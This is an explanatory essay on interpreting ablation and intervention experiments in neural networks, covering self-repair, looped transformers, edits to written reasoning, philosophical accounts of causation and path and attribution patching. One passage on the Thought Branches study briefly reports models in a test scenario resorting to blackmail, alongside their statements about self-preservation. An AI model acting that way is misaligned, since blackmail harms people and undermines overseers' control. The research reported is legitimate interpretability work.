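One lesson from the piston still applies to neural networks. An experimental result means little until the experimenter specifies what was free to respond. Removing A causes a drop of 0.6 if everything downstream can react and 2.0 if nothing can. Holding only some components fixed gives other results, which may fall between these or outside them, and none of these numbers is the true effect of A.

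The difference between a one-off push and a pin also has a counterpart in the residual stream. Researchers often study a direction in the stream, such as one that tracks whether a statement is true, rather than a component. Suppose the stream's value along some direction is 4 after layer 10, and each later layer restores half of any shortfall. A researcher can set the value to 0 once, after layer 10, or reset it to 0 after every later layer as well:

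| Value along the direction after layer | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact network | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Set to 0 once | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Set to 0 after every layer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the output depends on the value after layer 13, the single edit has almost no effect and the repeated edit has a large one. Both results are correct, because the single edit shows how the network responds to losing the information at one point, while the repeated edit shows how much the output depends on having that information at all.

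However, the repeated edit removes everything that later layers write along the direction, including anything they would have computed from other parts of the prompt even without the edit. A large effect therefore doesn't show that the value after layer 10 mattered, because layer 12 might have computed the same thing independently.

Researchers also have to choose which token positions to ablate. McGrath and colleagues ablated layers only at the last token of the prompt. Attention heads in later layers could still read the ablated layer's output at earlier tokens, and may have recovered some of the missing information from it. Ablating the layer at every position would prevent this but would also damage more of the computation.

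### Networks that feed their state back

Some networks do contain a loop. In 2019, Shaojie Bai and colleagues introduced deep equilibrium models, which replace a stack of different layers with one function f that the network applies until its internal state z stops changing:

z = f(x, z)

Here x is the input, and a state that satisfies the equation is a fixed point, also called an equilibrium. This is a cyclic model of the kind Bongers and colleagues study. Besserve and Schölkopf (2021), in *Learning soft interventions in complex equilibrium systems*, make the connection explicit but use it in the other direction, applying software techniques developed for deep equilibrium models to cyclic causal models of an economy in which the electricity and metal industries depend on each other's products. This lets them search for changes, such as a tax on energy, that move the economy to a better equilibrium.

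Looped transformers, also called recurrent-depth transformers, pass the residual stream through the same block of layers several times before producing each token, which adds computation without adding parameters. They usually run a set number of loops, whether or not they reach a fixed point. Running the loop 16 times is the same calculation as running 16 blocks with identical weights in a row, so an intervention has exactly one outcome. Missing or multiple solutions become a problem only when a researcher describes the network by its fixed-point equation.

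A one-line example shows how a settled loop responds to interventions. Let the rule be

new state = (old state + input) / 2

With an input of 1, the state settles at 1. An experimenter can then do four things:

| Action | State over the next loops | Settles at |
|---|---|---|
| Set the state to 9 once | 9, 5, 3, 2, 1.5, … | 1 |
| Change the input to 2 permanently | 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.88, … | 2 |
| Change the rule to divide by 3 | 1, 0.67, 0.56, 0.52, … | 0.5 |
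| Reset the state to 9 after every loop | 9, 9, 9, 9, … | 9 |

The one-off change washes out, while lasting changes to the input or the rule move the equilibrium. How far they move it depends on J, the fraction of a small change in the state that survives one pass through the loop:

change in the fixed point = immediate change / (1 − J)

In the example, J is ½. Raising the input by 1 adds 0.5 to the state on the first pass and moves the fixed point by 0.5 / (1 − 0.5) = 1. In a loop with J = −½, which counteracts changes, the fixed point would move by only 0.5 / 1.5 ≈ 0.33. One-off changes halve in size on each pass in both loops, but the first loop amplifies lasting changes and the second shrinks them. So we can't tell from the disappearance of a one-off change whether the network would amplify or shrink a lasting one.

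For real networks, the state is a long vector and J is a matrix, but the formula has the same form. *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation* (Anil, Pokle et al., 2022) and *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (Huang, Shi et al., 2026) both use it to calculate how a small change in the weights moves the fixed point.

This makes "ablating a head" ambiguous in a looped transformer. A researcher could remove the head's output in one loop, which changes the state once, or in every loop, which changes the rule. If the network reliably returns to the same fixed point, removing even an indispensable head in one early loop should have almost no effect on the answer.

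### Do one-off changes wash out in practice?

Anil and colleagues call a network path independent if it settles into the same state for a given input whatever state it starts from. To measure this, they let the network settle on two different inputs, then run each input again starting from the other's settled state. The score is the cosine similarity between the old and new settled states for the same input, so 1 means the swap made no difference.

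They then searched for the starting states that would disrupt the network most. On mazes larger than any in its training data, one network with a score of 1.00 still solved every maze from these states. Another, with a score of 0.32, dropped from its normal accuracy of 87% to zero. The two networks had learned different things because their designs don't guarantee path independence. Starting half of the training examples from random noise, or varying the number of loops during training, encouraged it.

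A network can be path independent even if its state never stops changing. One of their maze networks ended in a repeating cycle and still had a path-independence score of 0.99. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) describes a related pattern in language models. When the loop as a whole reaches a fixed point, each layer inside it has its own fixed point, so the residual stream keeps moving through the same sequence of states. A researcher who wants to hold a settled state fixed therefore has to specify which layer's output to hold.

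The network needs to receive the input on every pass through the loop. If it reads the prompt only once, as its starting state, the prompt is a one-off change, and a loop that erases the effects of one-off changes will erase the prompt's effect too. Labovich (2026), in *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers*, proves a version of this. If such a network converges to a stable fixed point, the influence of small changes in the starting input shrinks exponentially with the number of passes. For almost all weights, the fixed points are also isolated from one another and the same for every input, so the input can only affect which of them the network reaches. Supplying the input again on every pass removes this limit.

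Huginn, a looped language model with 3.5 billion parameters, re-reads the prompt on every loop and starts from random noise. *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers* (2026) adopts the same design because the combination pushes the network towards a fixed point that depends on the input. Blayney and colleagues ran four looped language models for up to 128 loops. Huginn and two others that re-read the prompt converged quickly, while Ouro, which reads the prompt only at the start, kept drifting. In untrained models, adding re-reading stabilized most designs but not the one with Ouro's arrangement of normalization layers, so re-reading alone isn't sufficient.

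In *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026) added random noise to the starting state of eight looped models, at the last token of the prompt. In the five models that read the prompt once, noise four times as large as the state produced broken or unrelated text. In the three that re-read it, noise fifty times as large left the proportion of fluent, relevant answers about the same.

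The two groups faced different tests, so this result isn't clean evidence that re-reading the prompt makes the effects of a disturbance fade. In models that read the prompt once, the starting state is the prompt, so the noise destroyed the question. Models that re-read the prompt start from a random state anyway, so the noise destroyed no information. Adding noise halfway through the loops would be a fairer comparison, because by then the state in both kinds of model holds information that noise could destroy.

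The same study shows that a model can settle without returning to its original state after a perturbation. LoopUS, one of the fragile models, settles on nearly every token, as does the larger version of Ouro, but both still give the wrong output after strong noise. A state that has stopped changing may therefore have stopped in the wrong place. The enzyme reaction also always settles, but not always in the same state.

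Loops can also make disturbances grow. *Rectified Looped Transformer* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares ordinary direct feedback, where each loop's output becomes the next loop's input, with a version that mixes the output with the previous input. Suppose one pass through the layers can enlarge a difference between two states by at most 50%. After eight loops of direct feedback, the difference could be 1.5⁸ ≈ 26 times as large. With the paper's mixing schedule, it could be at most 3.3 times as large. These are worst cases, but the experiments agree with them. When Li and colleagues added noise to the output of every loop, the prediction loss of a 278-million-parameter model rose by 2.86 with direct feedback and by 0.61 with mixing. Noise in every loop is closer to a lasting disturbance than to a single push, but noise added only at the start also displaced the final state less with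 mixing.

Whether a looped language model has a fixed point depends on its training as well as its design, and Huang and colleagues report that researchers disagree about whether it should have one. Normally, in each loop, a token attends to what earlier tokens had computed by the same loop. To test for a fixed point, they instead let each token attend only to the earlier tokens' final results, which should make no difference if those tokens had already settled. In a model that always trained with five loops, this raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 21%. When they trained the same kind of model by calculating the weight updates from only the last two loops, the increase was at most 3%.

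The equilibrium theory applies to some looped models but not others, even when they share an architecture. Before using it, a researcher should run the model for extra loops to see whether the state stays the same, and start it from several different states to see whether it reaches the same final state.

### Edits to written reasoning

Ordinary language models have another loop through the text they generate, because each token becomes part of the input for the next. An early mistake can therefore affect everything that follows. Many current models write long chains of reasoning before they answer, and researchers test whether the reasoning matters by editing a step and letting the model continue.

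An edit to text lasts longer than a perturbation to a looped state, because later loops overwrite the state, whereas the model rereads the edited words for every new token. If the answer recovers, the recovery resembles perfect adaptation, in which the change persists and something else offsets it, more than a disturbance fading away. Experiments can also vary how long a disturbance stays in the input. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026), which studies models that repeatedly process their own output, distinguishes text that the model sees for one generation from text that overwrites the next state, and proposes varying the two separately.

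In an early study of edited reasoning, *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Tamera Lanham and colleagues inserted mistakes into a model's written reasoning, let the model continue, and recorded how often the final answer changed. The answer depended heavily on the written steps in some tasks and very little in others. The paper uses "faithfulness" in another sense, to mean that the written reasoning reflects how the model actually reached its answer.

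An unchanged answer is hard to interpret for the same reason as a small ablation effect. Suppose a model works out 17 × 6 + 9 and writes "17 × 6 = 102". A researcher changes 102 to 112, and the model continues in one of three ways:

| Continuation | Answer | Role of the edited line |
|---|---|---|
| "Wait, 17 × 6 is 102. 102 + 9 = 111." | 111 | The model read the line and corrected it |
| "The total is 111." | 111 | Unclear |
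| "112 + 9 = 121." | 121 | The model used the line |

In the first case, the model plainly depends on the right intermediate result, since it restores that result before going on. The second case is harder to interpret, because the model may have worked out 111 from the question without using the written steps, or it may have corrected the line inside the forward pass without writing anything down. Someone who records only the answers would treat these two cases alike and conclude that the model did not use its written reasoning in either.

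Deleting a step has the same problem. If the researcher removes "17 × 6 = 102", the model may write it again and therefore give the same answer.

One remedy is to make the model answer immediately after the edit, so that it can't write a correction first. If it then outputs 121, but outputs 111 when it can continue freely, the written correction caused the recovery. If it outputs 111 both times, either it didn't use the edited line or it corrected the line internally, and the experiment can't distinguish these.

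Another approach is to stop the removed content from returning. In *Thought Branches* (2025), Uzay Macar, Paul Bogdan and colleagues generate many continuations from the same point. To remove a step, they resample repeatedly so that sentences with similar content don't reappear later. Important planning statements tended to come back after a single removal, but keeping them out changed the outcome a great deal. Someone who deleted such a statement only once would have underestimated its effect. By contrast, when models in a test scenario resorted to blackmail, their statements about self-preservation had little effect on that decision, even though they sounded like the reason for it.

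Macar and colleagues also found that sentences researchers write and insert themselves have smaller and less stable effects than resampled text. This may be because the model would never have produced many of these sentences at that point, so its continuation is partly a response to their oddity. Ablation has the same weakness when it puts a value into the network that no real input would produce.

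Resampling to keep a statement out of the whole text is like resetting a direction after every layer. It has the same drawback, because it also blocks other ways the model might have reached the same plan later. A large effect shows that the outcome depends on the plan appearing somewhere in the text, but not that it depended on the sentence where the plan first appeared.

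## Is a component still a cause if removing it changes nothing?

Under a simple test for causation, which lawyers call the but-for test, A caused B if B would not have happened without A. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, traces most of the recent definitions of causation back to a 1973 version of this idea by the philosopher David Lewis. In an ordinary ablation, a researcher applies the but-for test to a network by removing a component and checking whether the answer changes.

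Testing for a cause by asking whether the outcome would have happened without it fails when something else would have produced the same outcome. Suppose a grease fire and lightning set a house alight at the same moment, and either would have burned it down. With only one of them, the house would still have burned, so by this test neither caused the damage. Philosophers call this overdetermination. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, uses the example to argue that a part of a model may have a causal role even if changing it leaves the model's behaviour the same.

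In preemption, one cause produces the effect and prevents another from doing so. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock shatters it a moment before Billy's arrives. Only Suzy's rock hits the bottle, whereas both fires burned the house. Her throw still fails the test, because Billy's rock would have broken the bottle if she hadn't thrown.

### What single ablations miss

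Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, finds both patterns relevant to neural networks. Backup heads are a case of preemption, with the original head as Suzy and the backup as Billy. Mueller expects a researcher who ablates one component at a time to find the original but miss the backup, which has an effect only once the original is gone. This is right if the backup restores only part of the lost output, but if it restores all of it, ablating the original changes nothing either, and the researcher misses both heads.

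Overdetermination could arise wherever a component's response levels off. Suppose that a neuron's activation follows an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and two earlier neurons both push it up:

| Earlier neurons working | Activation |
|---|---|
| Both | 0.9997 |
| Either one alone | 0.95 |
| Neither | 0.12 |

Removing either of the two earlier neurons alone lowers the activation by about 0.05, but removing both lowers it by 0.88. A search that tests neurons one at a time and keeps only those with large effects would discard both.

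Such a search might also miss some kinds of information more often than others, because a network may store them more redundantly. Testing every combination of components would take far too long. Preemption is easier to handle, since a researcher can ablate the components already found and search again, as Wang and colleagues did with the name-movers. With overdetermination, the first search finds no components to ablate. Mueller therefore recommends activating components on prompts where they are normally inactive, as well as ablating them where they are active, and using more varied prompts. A neuron that detects geography and one that detects politics may both raise the logits of country names on one narrow set of prompts but behave differently on others.

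When Mueller wrote, nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and the combined effect of several components was usually the sum of their separate effects. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, provide some evidence for it in GPT-2 small. They searched for important connections, in which one component takes another's output as input, first by corrupting connections in a normal run and then by restoring them in a corrupted run. When either of two inputs is enough on its own, which they call an OR gate, only the second search reliably finds both.

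On the IOI task, removing one connection of an OR gate hardly changed the output. Almost all the connections into each gate came from components with the same function, which suggests that these components are interchangeable. This looks more like the two fires than the two rocks, because the other sender must have been sending the same output all along. Removing a connection changes only the receiving component's input, and the other sender comes earlier in the network, so the removal can't affect it.

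The evidence has two weaknesses, though. Chen and colleagues classified these connections as OR gates because the first search had missed them, so removing one has a small effect partly because of how they were selected. They also measured the model's final output, which later components could have restored. Measuring the receiving component's own output would rule out that possibility.

Looking only for effects on the answer can also hide how a network builds its intermediate results. Mueller gives the example of a hiker who sees a boulder rolling towards him, ducks and survives. The boulder made him duck and ducking saved his life, but he would also have survived if there had been no boulder. Causal dependence therefore doesn't always carry through from the first step of a chain to the last.

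In Pythia-70M, earlier researchers found a feature in the fourth attention layer that helps the model continue numbered lists, but their circuit included nothing that feeds into it. Mueller repeated the search using the feature's own activation as the outcome instead of the model's answer, and found a chain of earlier features that detect individual numbers, then sequences of numbers, then increasing sequences.

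### Actual causes

Halpern distinguishes general causal claims, such as "smoking causes lung cancer", from claims about actual causation, which concern one particular event. Halpern and Pearl first published a definition of actual cause in 2001, and Halpern's modified version of 2015 is the simplest of the three versions. The cause X can be one variable or several. X having the value x is an actual cause of an outcome if:

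1. X did have the value x, and the outcome did occur.
2. There is some other value x′, and some set W of other variables (possibly empty), such that the outcome would not have occurred if X had been x′ and every variable in W had kept its actual value.
3. No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

The second condition is the but-for test, except that we can hold other things fixed. In the bottle example, Billy's rock didn't hit. If we hold that fixed and take away Suzy's throw, the bottle doesn't shatter, so her throw is a cause. If we take away Billy's throw, the bottle shatters whatever we hold fixed, so his throw isn't a cause.

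The burning house is different because both fires actually burned. If we remove the grease fire and hold the lightning fixed, the house still burns. It survives only if we remove both, so the cause is the grease fire and the lightning together, and each is only part of a cause. The original definition allowed us to imagine that the lightning hadn't struck, so it counted each fire as a cause by itself. Later definitions vary too. According to *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026), Sander Beckers defines a cause as a necessary element of a set of conditions that suffices for the outcome. The grease fire would qualify, since it was enough to burn the house down.

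### Applying the definition to the toy circuit

Suppose the outcome is a margin above 2. The intact margin is 3.0, and removing head A lowers it to 2.4, which is still above 2, so A fails the but-for test. But if we remove A while holding head C at its intact output, the margin falls to 1.0 whether C is a backup or an opponent, so A is an actual cause in both cases.

Removing head B also leaves a margin of 2.4, so B has the same total effect as A. But no other component responds to B's removal, so holding components fixed can't lower the margin further. Unlike A, then, B isn't a cause of this outcome by itself. C isn't a cause in either scenario, because removing it from the intact network leaves the margin at 3.0 or raises it to 4.4.

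McGrath and colleagues asked whether the component responsible for an output is the one that acts in the intact network or the ones that compensate after an ablation, and suggested that actual causality might help answer this. Under this definition, the component that acted is responsible. Real backups are less clear-cut than C, because the eight backups in GPT-2 small already support the right name before any ablation.

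This verdict required no new experiment. The run with A removed and C held fixed already gives A's direct effect of −2.0, and applying the definition only requires comparing that run's margin of 1.0 with a threshold.

The definition also identifies causes that direct effects miss, such as heads that act by steering the name-movers. If a second steering head takes over when the first fails, the first has almost no total or direct effect. But if we remove the first, hold only the second at its output in the intact network, and let the name-movers respond, the margin falls, which shows the first head's role.

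The difficulty is knowing which components to hold fixed. A head in the first layer of GPT-2 small has 132 heads in later layers, so there are about 10⁴⁰ possible sets of later heads to hold fixed. Halpern proves that deciding whether a single variable is an actual cause is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Even so, the modified definition is easier to compute than the earlier ones, which is one reason *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) adopts it.

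A yes-or-no verdict also depends on where we put the threshold:

| Outcome | A removed, C free (2.4) | A removed, C held (1.0) | Is A a cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin above 2.5 | Outcome fails | Outcome fails | Yes, even by the but-for test |
| Margin above 2 | Outcome holds | Outcome fails | Yes, but only with C held |
| Margin above 0 | Outcome holds | Outcome holds | Not by itself |

Most people would ask about the last row, because a margin above 0 means that the model ranks the right name above the wrong one. A supplies two thirds of the intact margin, but it isn't by itself a cause of that ranking, because the other components would have been enough without it. Halpern has a similar example, in which one company dumps 100 kilograms of a pollutant into a river, another dumps 60, and the fish die. If it takes 120 kilograms to kill the fish, each company is a cause. If it takes 80,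 only the first company is, and if it takes 50, neither is a cause except jointly. The direct effect avoids this problem because it is a quantity and doesn't depend on a threshold.

The definition also classifies A the same way whether C is a backup or an opponent, although people's intuitions may differ. In another of Halpern's examples, a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee. An assassin then adds poison, but only because the antidote is there, and the victim survives. If we hold the poison fixed and remove the antidote, the victim dies, so the bodyguard's action counts as a cause of survival. Halpern accepts that this seems wrong, because the antidote only neutralized a danger it had caused.

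An opponent that completely cancels A would have the same structure. It writes against A only because A has written something, and would have been harmless without A. Halpern's remedy is to disregard imagined situations that are less normal than what actually happened, such as one in which the assassin poisons coffee that contains no antidote. This remedy is hard to apply to a network, because a state in which A is missing but C behaves as if A were present arises only when an experimenter creates it. That is true whether C is a backup or an opponent, and neither state is obviously more normal than the other.

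### Woodward's interventions

The philosopher James Woodward developed the best-known interventionist account of causation in his 2003 book *Making Things Happen*. On this account, X causes Y if intervening on X would change Y under suitable conditions. Eberhardt's *Direct Cause* quotes Woodward's definition of a direct cause, under which X is a direct cause of Z, relative to a set of variables, if some possible intervention on X changes Z while other interventions hold every other variable in the set at *some* value.

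Halpern's definition lets us hold variables only at the values they actually had, but Woodward's allows any value. Eberhardt uses a car to explain why we would allow any value. If the battery is dead, filling the tank doesn't affect whether the engine starts. We still want to call fuel a cause of the engine starting, because it makes a difference when the battery is charged.

Changing C, a dormant backup, has no effect while A works, but if we hold A at its ablated value, removing C lowers the margin by 1.4. C is therefore a direct cause of the margin on Woodward's definition, though it isn't an actual cause on this run on Halpern's. The two definitions are compatible because Woodward's describes how the network is wired, while Halpern's describes what happened on one prompt.

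Eberhardt also constructs a case that Woodward's definition does not capture. X directly affects Z, but two unobserved variables hide the effect from every experiment that fixes or randomizes the observed ones. Interpretability researchers can avoid this problem because they can inspect and change every variable in a network.

### Does removing a part create a different system?

Interventionist accounts usually assume modularity, the idea that an experimenter can change one mechanism without changing the others. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright has argued that many real systems don't work this way. The philosopher Sandra Mitchell has raised a related problem about gene knockouts, experiments in which biologists disable a gene to find out what it does. If the rest of the genetic network reorganizes in response, the results may apply to the reorganized organism and not the normal one.

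A zebrafish gene called *egfl7* shows how this can happen. It codes for a protein in the material that surrounds the cells lining blood vessels. Biologists could take the protein away by mutating the gene or by knockdown, which meant injecting embryos with a morpholino, a short synthetic molecule that binds to the gene's RNA and stops cells from using it to make the protein. *Genetic compensation* (El-Brolosy and Stainier, 2017) recounts that the knockdown caused severe defects in the blood vessels, while most mutants had no obvious defects.

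One possible explanation was that the morpholino was toxic and *egfl7* did little. Rossi, Kontarakis and colleagues tested this in *Genetic compensation induced by deleterious mutations but not gene knockdowns* (2015) by injecting the same morpholino into the mutants. A toxic morpholino should have harmed them too, but they had few or no defects. The researchers also found that the mutants produced more Emilins, which are other proteins from the same surrounding material, and that non-mutant embryos injected with the morpholino didn't. This suggests that the mutants were healthy at least partly because Emilins made up for the missing protein.

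The gene *egfl7* matters for blood vessels in normal fish, which develop with less Emilin than the mutants do. Someone who had studied only the mutants could easily have concluded that it hardly matters.

Losing the protein doesn't seem to trigger the compensation, because the knockdown also reduced the protein but didn't raise the Emilins. A second gene in the same study, *vegfaa*, gave a similar result. Mutating *vegfaa* raised the activity of a related gene, but blocking the function of the Vegfaa protein didn't, even though it caused the same defects as the mutation. Later research suggests that the trigger is the breakdown of the faulty RNA that some mutated genes produce.

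Compensation doesn't explain every such disagreement between the two methods. *Knockout, Knockdown, and the Schrödinger Paradox*, a 2024 review, reports that the differences often come from side effects of the knockdown, especially with morpholinos. It also reports that compensation can depend on age, appearing in older fish but not in younger ones with the same mutation.

### Why ablation differs from mutation

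An ablated transformer differs from the mutant fish in that its weights stay fixed, so every component except the ablated one computes the same function as before. Later components produce different outputs only because they receive different inputs. In the terms of a structural causal model, the experimenter has replaced one equation and left the rest alone, as modularity requires.

Some biological compensation works like this. Mice without the gene *Rpl22* make proteins normally because a related gene, *Rpl22l1*, becomes more active. El-Brolosy and Stainier explain that the RPL22 protein normally inhibits *Rpl22l1*, so losing the protein lifts the inhibition. A backup head could respond to a missing name-mover in the same way, through a connection that existed before the damage. The knockout would then show that one part of the normal system had been inhibiting another.

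The objection still applies to simplified descriptions of a network, which may not be modular even though the full network is. Suppose a researcher draws a circuit for the toy example that shows C contributing a constant 0. The diagram is accurate for the intact network but gives the wrong margin once A is removed, because C's contribution changes when A is removed.

A network that someone ablates and then trains further would be a closer match for the mutant fish. Training would change the weights of the remaining components, so a test of the retrained network would measure different mechanisms from those in the original.

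We can also rerun the same computation in a network with different interventions, whereas a biologist can't raise the same embryo twice. Yetman compares this to having a time machine. To find out whether a grease fire or lightning burned a house down, we could go back and prevent the grease fire, then go back again and prevent the lightning instead. If the house burned both times, Yetman concludes, the fire was overdetermined. But the house would also burn both times if neither had been enough to destroy it and an electrical fault had. To rule this out, we need a third run that prevents both, which in a network takes one more forward pass.

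### Four things that "this component matters" can mean

None of the main philosophical theories has produced a complete analysis of causation. *Metaphysics of Causation*, a short book from Cambridge University Press, draws this conclusion but adds that some of the theories help to separate several useful concepts, including total, contributing, direct and actual cause. Claims about components need a similar separation, because "this component matters" can mean at least four things:

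- **It contributed on this run.** A added 2.0 to the margin. C added nothing if it was a backup.
- **The output depends on it.** Removing A or B lowers the margin by 0.6 when the rest of the network can respond.
- **It could do the job if needed.** If C is a backup, it can supply 1.4 of what A supplied. If C is an opponent, it can't supply any of it.
- **The network would be worse without it on average.** This depends on A's effects across many prompts, so nothing that happens on one prompt can establish it.

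Rushing and Nanda asked whether a head is irrelevant or important if the network fully compensates for its removal. Such a head contributed on a given run, but the output doesn't depend on it. Beyond these two facts, there is nothing further to discover about that run, although people may still disagree about which fact should decide whether the head is called "important".

The average effect of removing a component can differ from the effect on particular inputs. The copy-suppression head in GPT-2 small lowers the correct name's logit on indirect object identification (IOI) prompts, but it improves the model's predictions on ordinary text. A component can also be decisive in rare cases and barely affect the average. If removing a head raises the prediction error by 2 on one token in 10,000 and changes nothing elsewhere, the average error rises by only 0.0002.

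A network can lack a component because it was removed after training or because the network was trained without it. Ablation measures performance only in the first case. A network trained without the component from the start would have learned different weights and might do just as well, so a large average loss after ablation doesn't show that a model needs such a component to learn the task.

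## Which experiment supports which claim about a component?

To test a claim about a component, a researcher has to choose what to change and what to hold fixed. Many mistakes about compensated components come from running the experiment for one claim and reporting another. In this table, A and B are components, and B comes later in the network:

| Claim | Experiment | What stays fixed | Commonest wrong inference |
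|---|---|---|---|
| A contributes directly to the answer | Replace A's output only where the final matrix reads it | Every other component and the normalization factor | The model needs A |
| The answer depends on A | Replace A's output everywhere | Nothing | A small effect means that A did nothing |
| A acts through B | Replace A's output only where B reads it | The other heads between A and B | A small effect on the answer means that B ignores A |
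| B's response restores the answer when A is gone | Remove A and freeze B | B, at its intact output | B must be a backup |
| B can back A up | Remove A, then B, then both | Nothing | B is irrelevant if removing it from the intact network changes nothing |
| These components are a complete circuit | Remove the same parts from the circuit and from the whole model | In the circuit's runs, everything outside it, at replacement values | A circuit that gives the right answer has no parts missing |

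### Path patching

The claim that A acts through B needs an experiment that changes what B reads from A and leaves A's other effects alone. Wang and colleagues developed path patching for this. It takes four runs:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and save every head's output.
2. Run it on a matching prompt with three unrelated names and save those outputs too.
3. Run the original prompt with A's output from the second prompt and every other head frozen at its original output. Save the input that B receives.
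4. Run the original prompt again with B's input from step 3, and let everything after B respond.

Wang and colleagues used this method to find the heads that affect the name-movers in GPT-2 small. They took B to be the name-movers' queries, which determine where those heads attend. Patching four heads in layers 7 and 8 through this path lowered the margin. Patching all four also made the name-movers attend more to the repeated name.

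The margin can understate the importance of such a path, because step 4 lets later heads make up for the name-movers' mistake. But they can't undo the change in the name-movers' attention. So to show that A influences B, it is better to measure B itself and use the margin only for claims about the answer.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extend the method to any set of paths. They write the network as a formula in which each path has its own copy of the prompt. For a network with two layers, f₁ and f₂, that each add their output to the residual stream, this is

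output = x₁ + f₁(x₂) + f₂(x₃ + f₁(x₄))

Normally all four copies are the same. To test whether the second layer uses the first layer's output, the researcher replaces only x₄ with another prompt.

The simplest explanation of induction heads is that they need only a previous-token head and the tokens themselves. When this was tested in a two-layer model without MLP layers, these paths explained only 28% of the induction heads' effect on the prediction error. Adding routes through other first-layer heads that read the same tokens raised this to 49%. The score uses the absolute error on each token, so better predictions on some tokens can't offset worse ones on others.

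### Freezing later components

Freezing a component means holding its output, after an ablation, at the value it had in the intact network. Comparing runs that freeze different components shows where the repair comes from. Rushing and Nanda discovered the role of normalization this way. They ablated a head and froze everything downstream except the normalization factor, and the logit recovered noticeably compared with a run in which they froze that factor too.

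Freezing the normalization factor during ablations has been suggested as one way to keep the network closer to its usual state. That makes sense for a claim about what other components do. But someone who wants to know what deleting a head would do to a working model should let the factor change, as it would in that model.

Freezing components one at a time can miss the repair completely. Suppose head C restores 1.4 of the margin after A's removal, and head D in a later layer would do the same if C didn't. Freezing only C doesn't change the margin, because D restores the 1.4 instead. Freezing only D doesn't change it either, because D wasn't responding while C was active. Freezing both lowers the margin by 1.4.

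### Estimating effects from gradients

Ablating every component separately is too slow for large models. On a prompt of 1,024 tokens, a 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model has 2.7 billion neuron activations to test. Attribution patching estimates all of their effects from two forward passes and one backward pass:

estimated effect = (replacement value − original value) × gradient

The gradient measures how fast the output changes when the component changes slightly. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) found two situations in which estimates based on it miss components with large effects.

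Saturation is one reason a gradient can misestimate the effect of an intervention. If a head already puts nearly all its attention on one token, a small change has almost no effect, though a full replacement might move the attention elsewhere. Kramár and colleagues therefore recalculate the attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for the rest of the network. In a test on attention heads in Pythia-12B, most of the improvement came from this correction.

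The other source of error in gradient estimates is cancellation, which matters more for self-repair. Suppose removing a head has a direct effect of −2.0 and later components restore 1.9, so the total effect is −0.1. If the gradient overestimates the restoration by 5%, it gives 1.995, and the estimated total effect is −0.005, a twentieth of the true value.

The paper's solution, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. Suppose the network in the example has ten layers and one of them does all the restoring. Blocking that layer gives an estimate of 2.0, blocking the head's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other eight gives 0.005. With the paper's scaling, the head's score is (2.0 + 8 × 0.005) / 9 ≈ 0.23, which is large enough to notice.

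Three neurons in Pythia-12B whose effects the plain method had badly underestimated fit this explanation reasonably well. Two had direct effects 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, while the median ratio among neurons with any direct effect was 0.77. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect routes. GradDrop helped less when the researchers averaged over many prompts, because a component whose effects cancel on one prompt often has a visible effect on another.

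Even so, attribution patching does not test direct contribution, because it still estimates the total effect. The recommended procedure is to rank components by these estimates and then check the top ones by actually ablating them. In the example, ablating the head would show a total effect of 0.1, so a researcher might discard it as a false positive even though its direct effect is 2.0.

### Choosing the replacement value

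Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish the damage an ablation does by deleting information the network was using from the damage it may do by inserting false information, which they call spoofing. For example, replacing a name-mover's output with its output on another prompt removes "Mary" and may also insert "Susan".

One way to reduce spoofing is to replace the component's output with the constant that keeps the ablated model's predictions as close as possible to the intact model's, averaged over the task. Gradient descent searches for this constant, starting from the component's average output. Because the same constant is used for every prompt, it carries no information about any particular one.

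On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, for the median attention head or MLP layer, optimal ablation caused 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as resample ablation and 33% as much as mean ablation. Li and Janson attribute the whole difference to spoofing, since the optimal constant removes just as much information about the prompt as the other methods do. If so, most of the damage from the standard methods comes from the values they insert, at least for a typical component on this task.

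Optimal ablation is a good test of whether the network could do without the information a component carries, but a poor test of whether the component contributed to the output. The procedure chooses a constant to replace the component's output while everything downstream can still respond, so it will favour a value that activates backup components more fully. A head that writes most of the answer could therefore have an optimal-ablation effect close to zero.

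The direction of the swap matters too. Researchers call corrupting a component in a normal run noising, and restoring it in a corrupted run denoising. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that the two effects differ by an interaction term:

interaction = effect of noising − effect of denoising

Here both effects are positive when the component helps. The term measures how much the component's effect depends on what the rest of the network is doing.

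The two experiments give very different results for head 9 in layer 9 of GPT-2 small, one of the three name-movers. Adding its normal output to a run with three unrelated names raises the margin by 2.58, more than for any other head. Removing that output from the normal run lowers the margin by only 0.29, which ranks the head twelfth. Neither figure is its direct effect in the intact network. The first may be so large partly because the corrupted prompt doesn't contain the right name, so the copy-suppression head has no earlier "Mary" to attend to and can't counteract the name-mover as it usually does.

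Denoising can also miss components that matter in the normal run. Restoring the normal outputs of the early heads that detect the repeated name has almost no effect in the corrupted run, because the heads that use those outputs lack the other inputs they need. Removing the early heads from the normal run clearly damages performance. A researcher who ranked heads by denoising would leave out eight of the nine early heads in the circuit.

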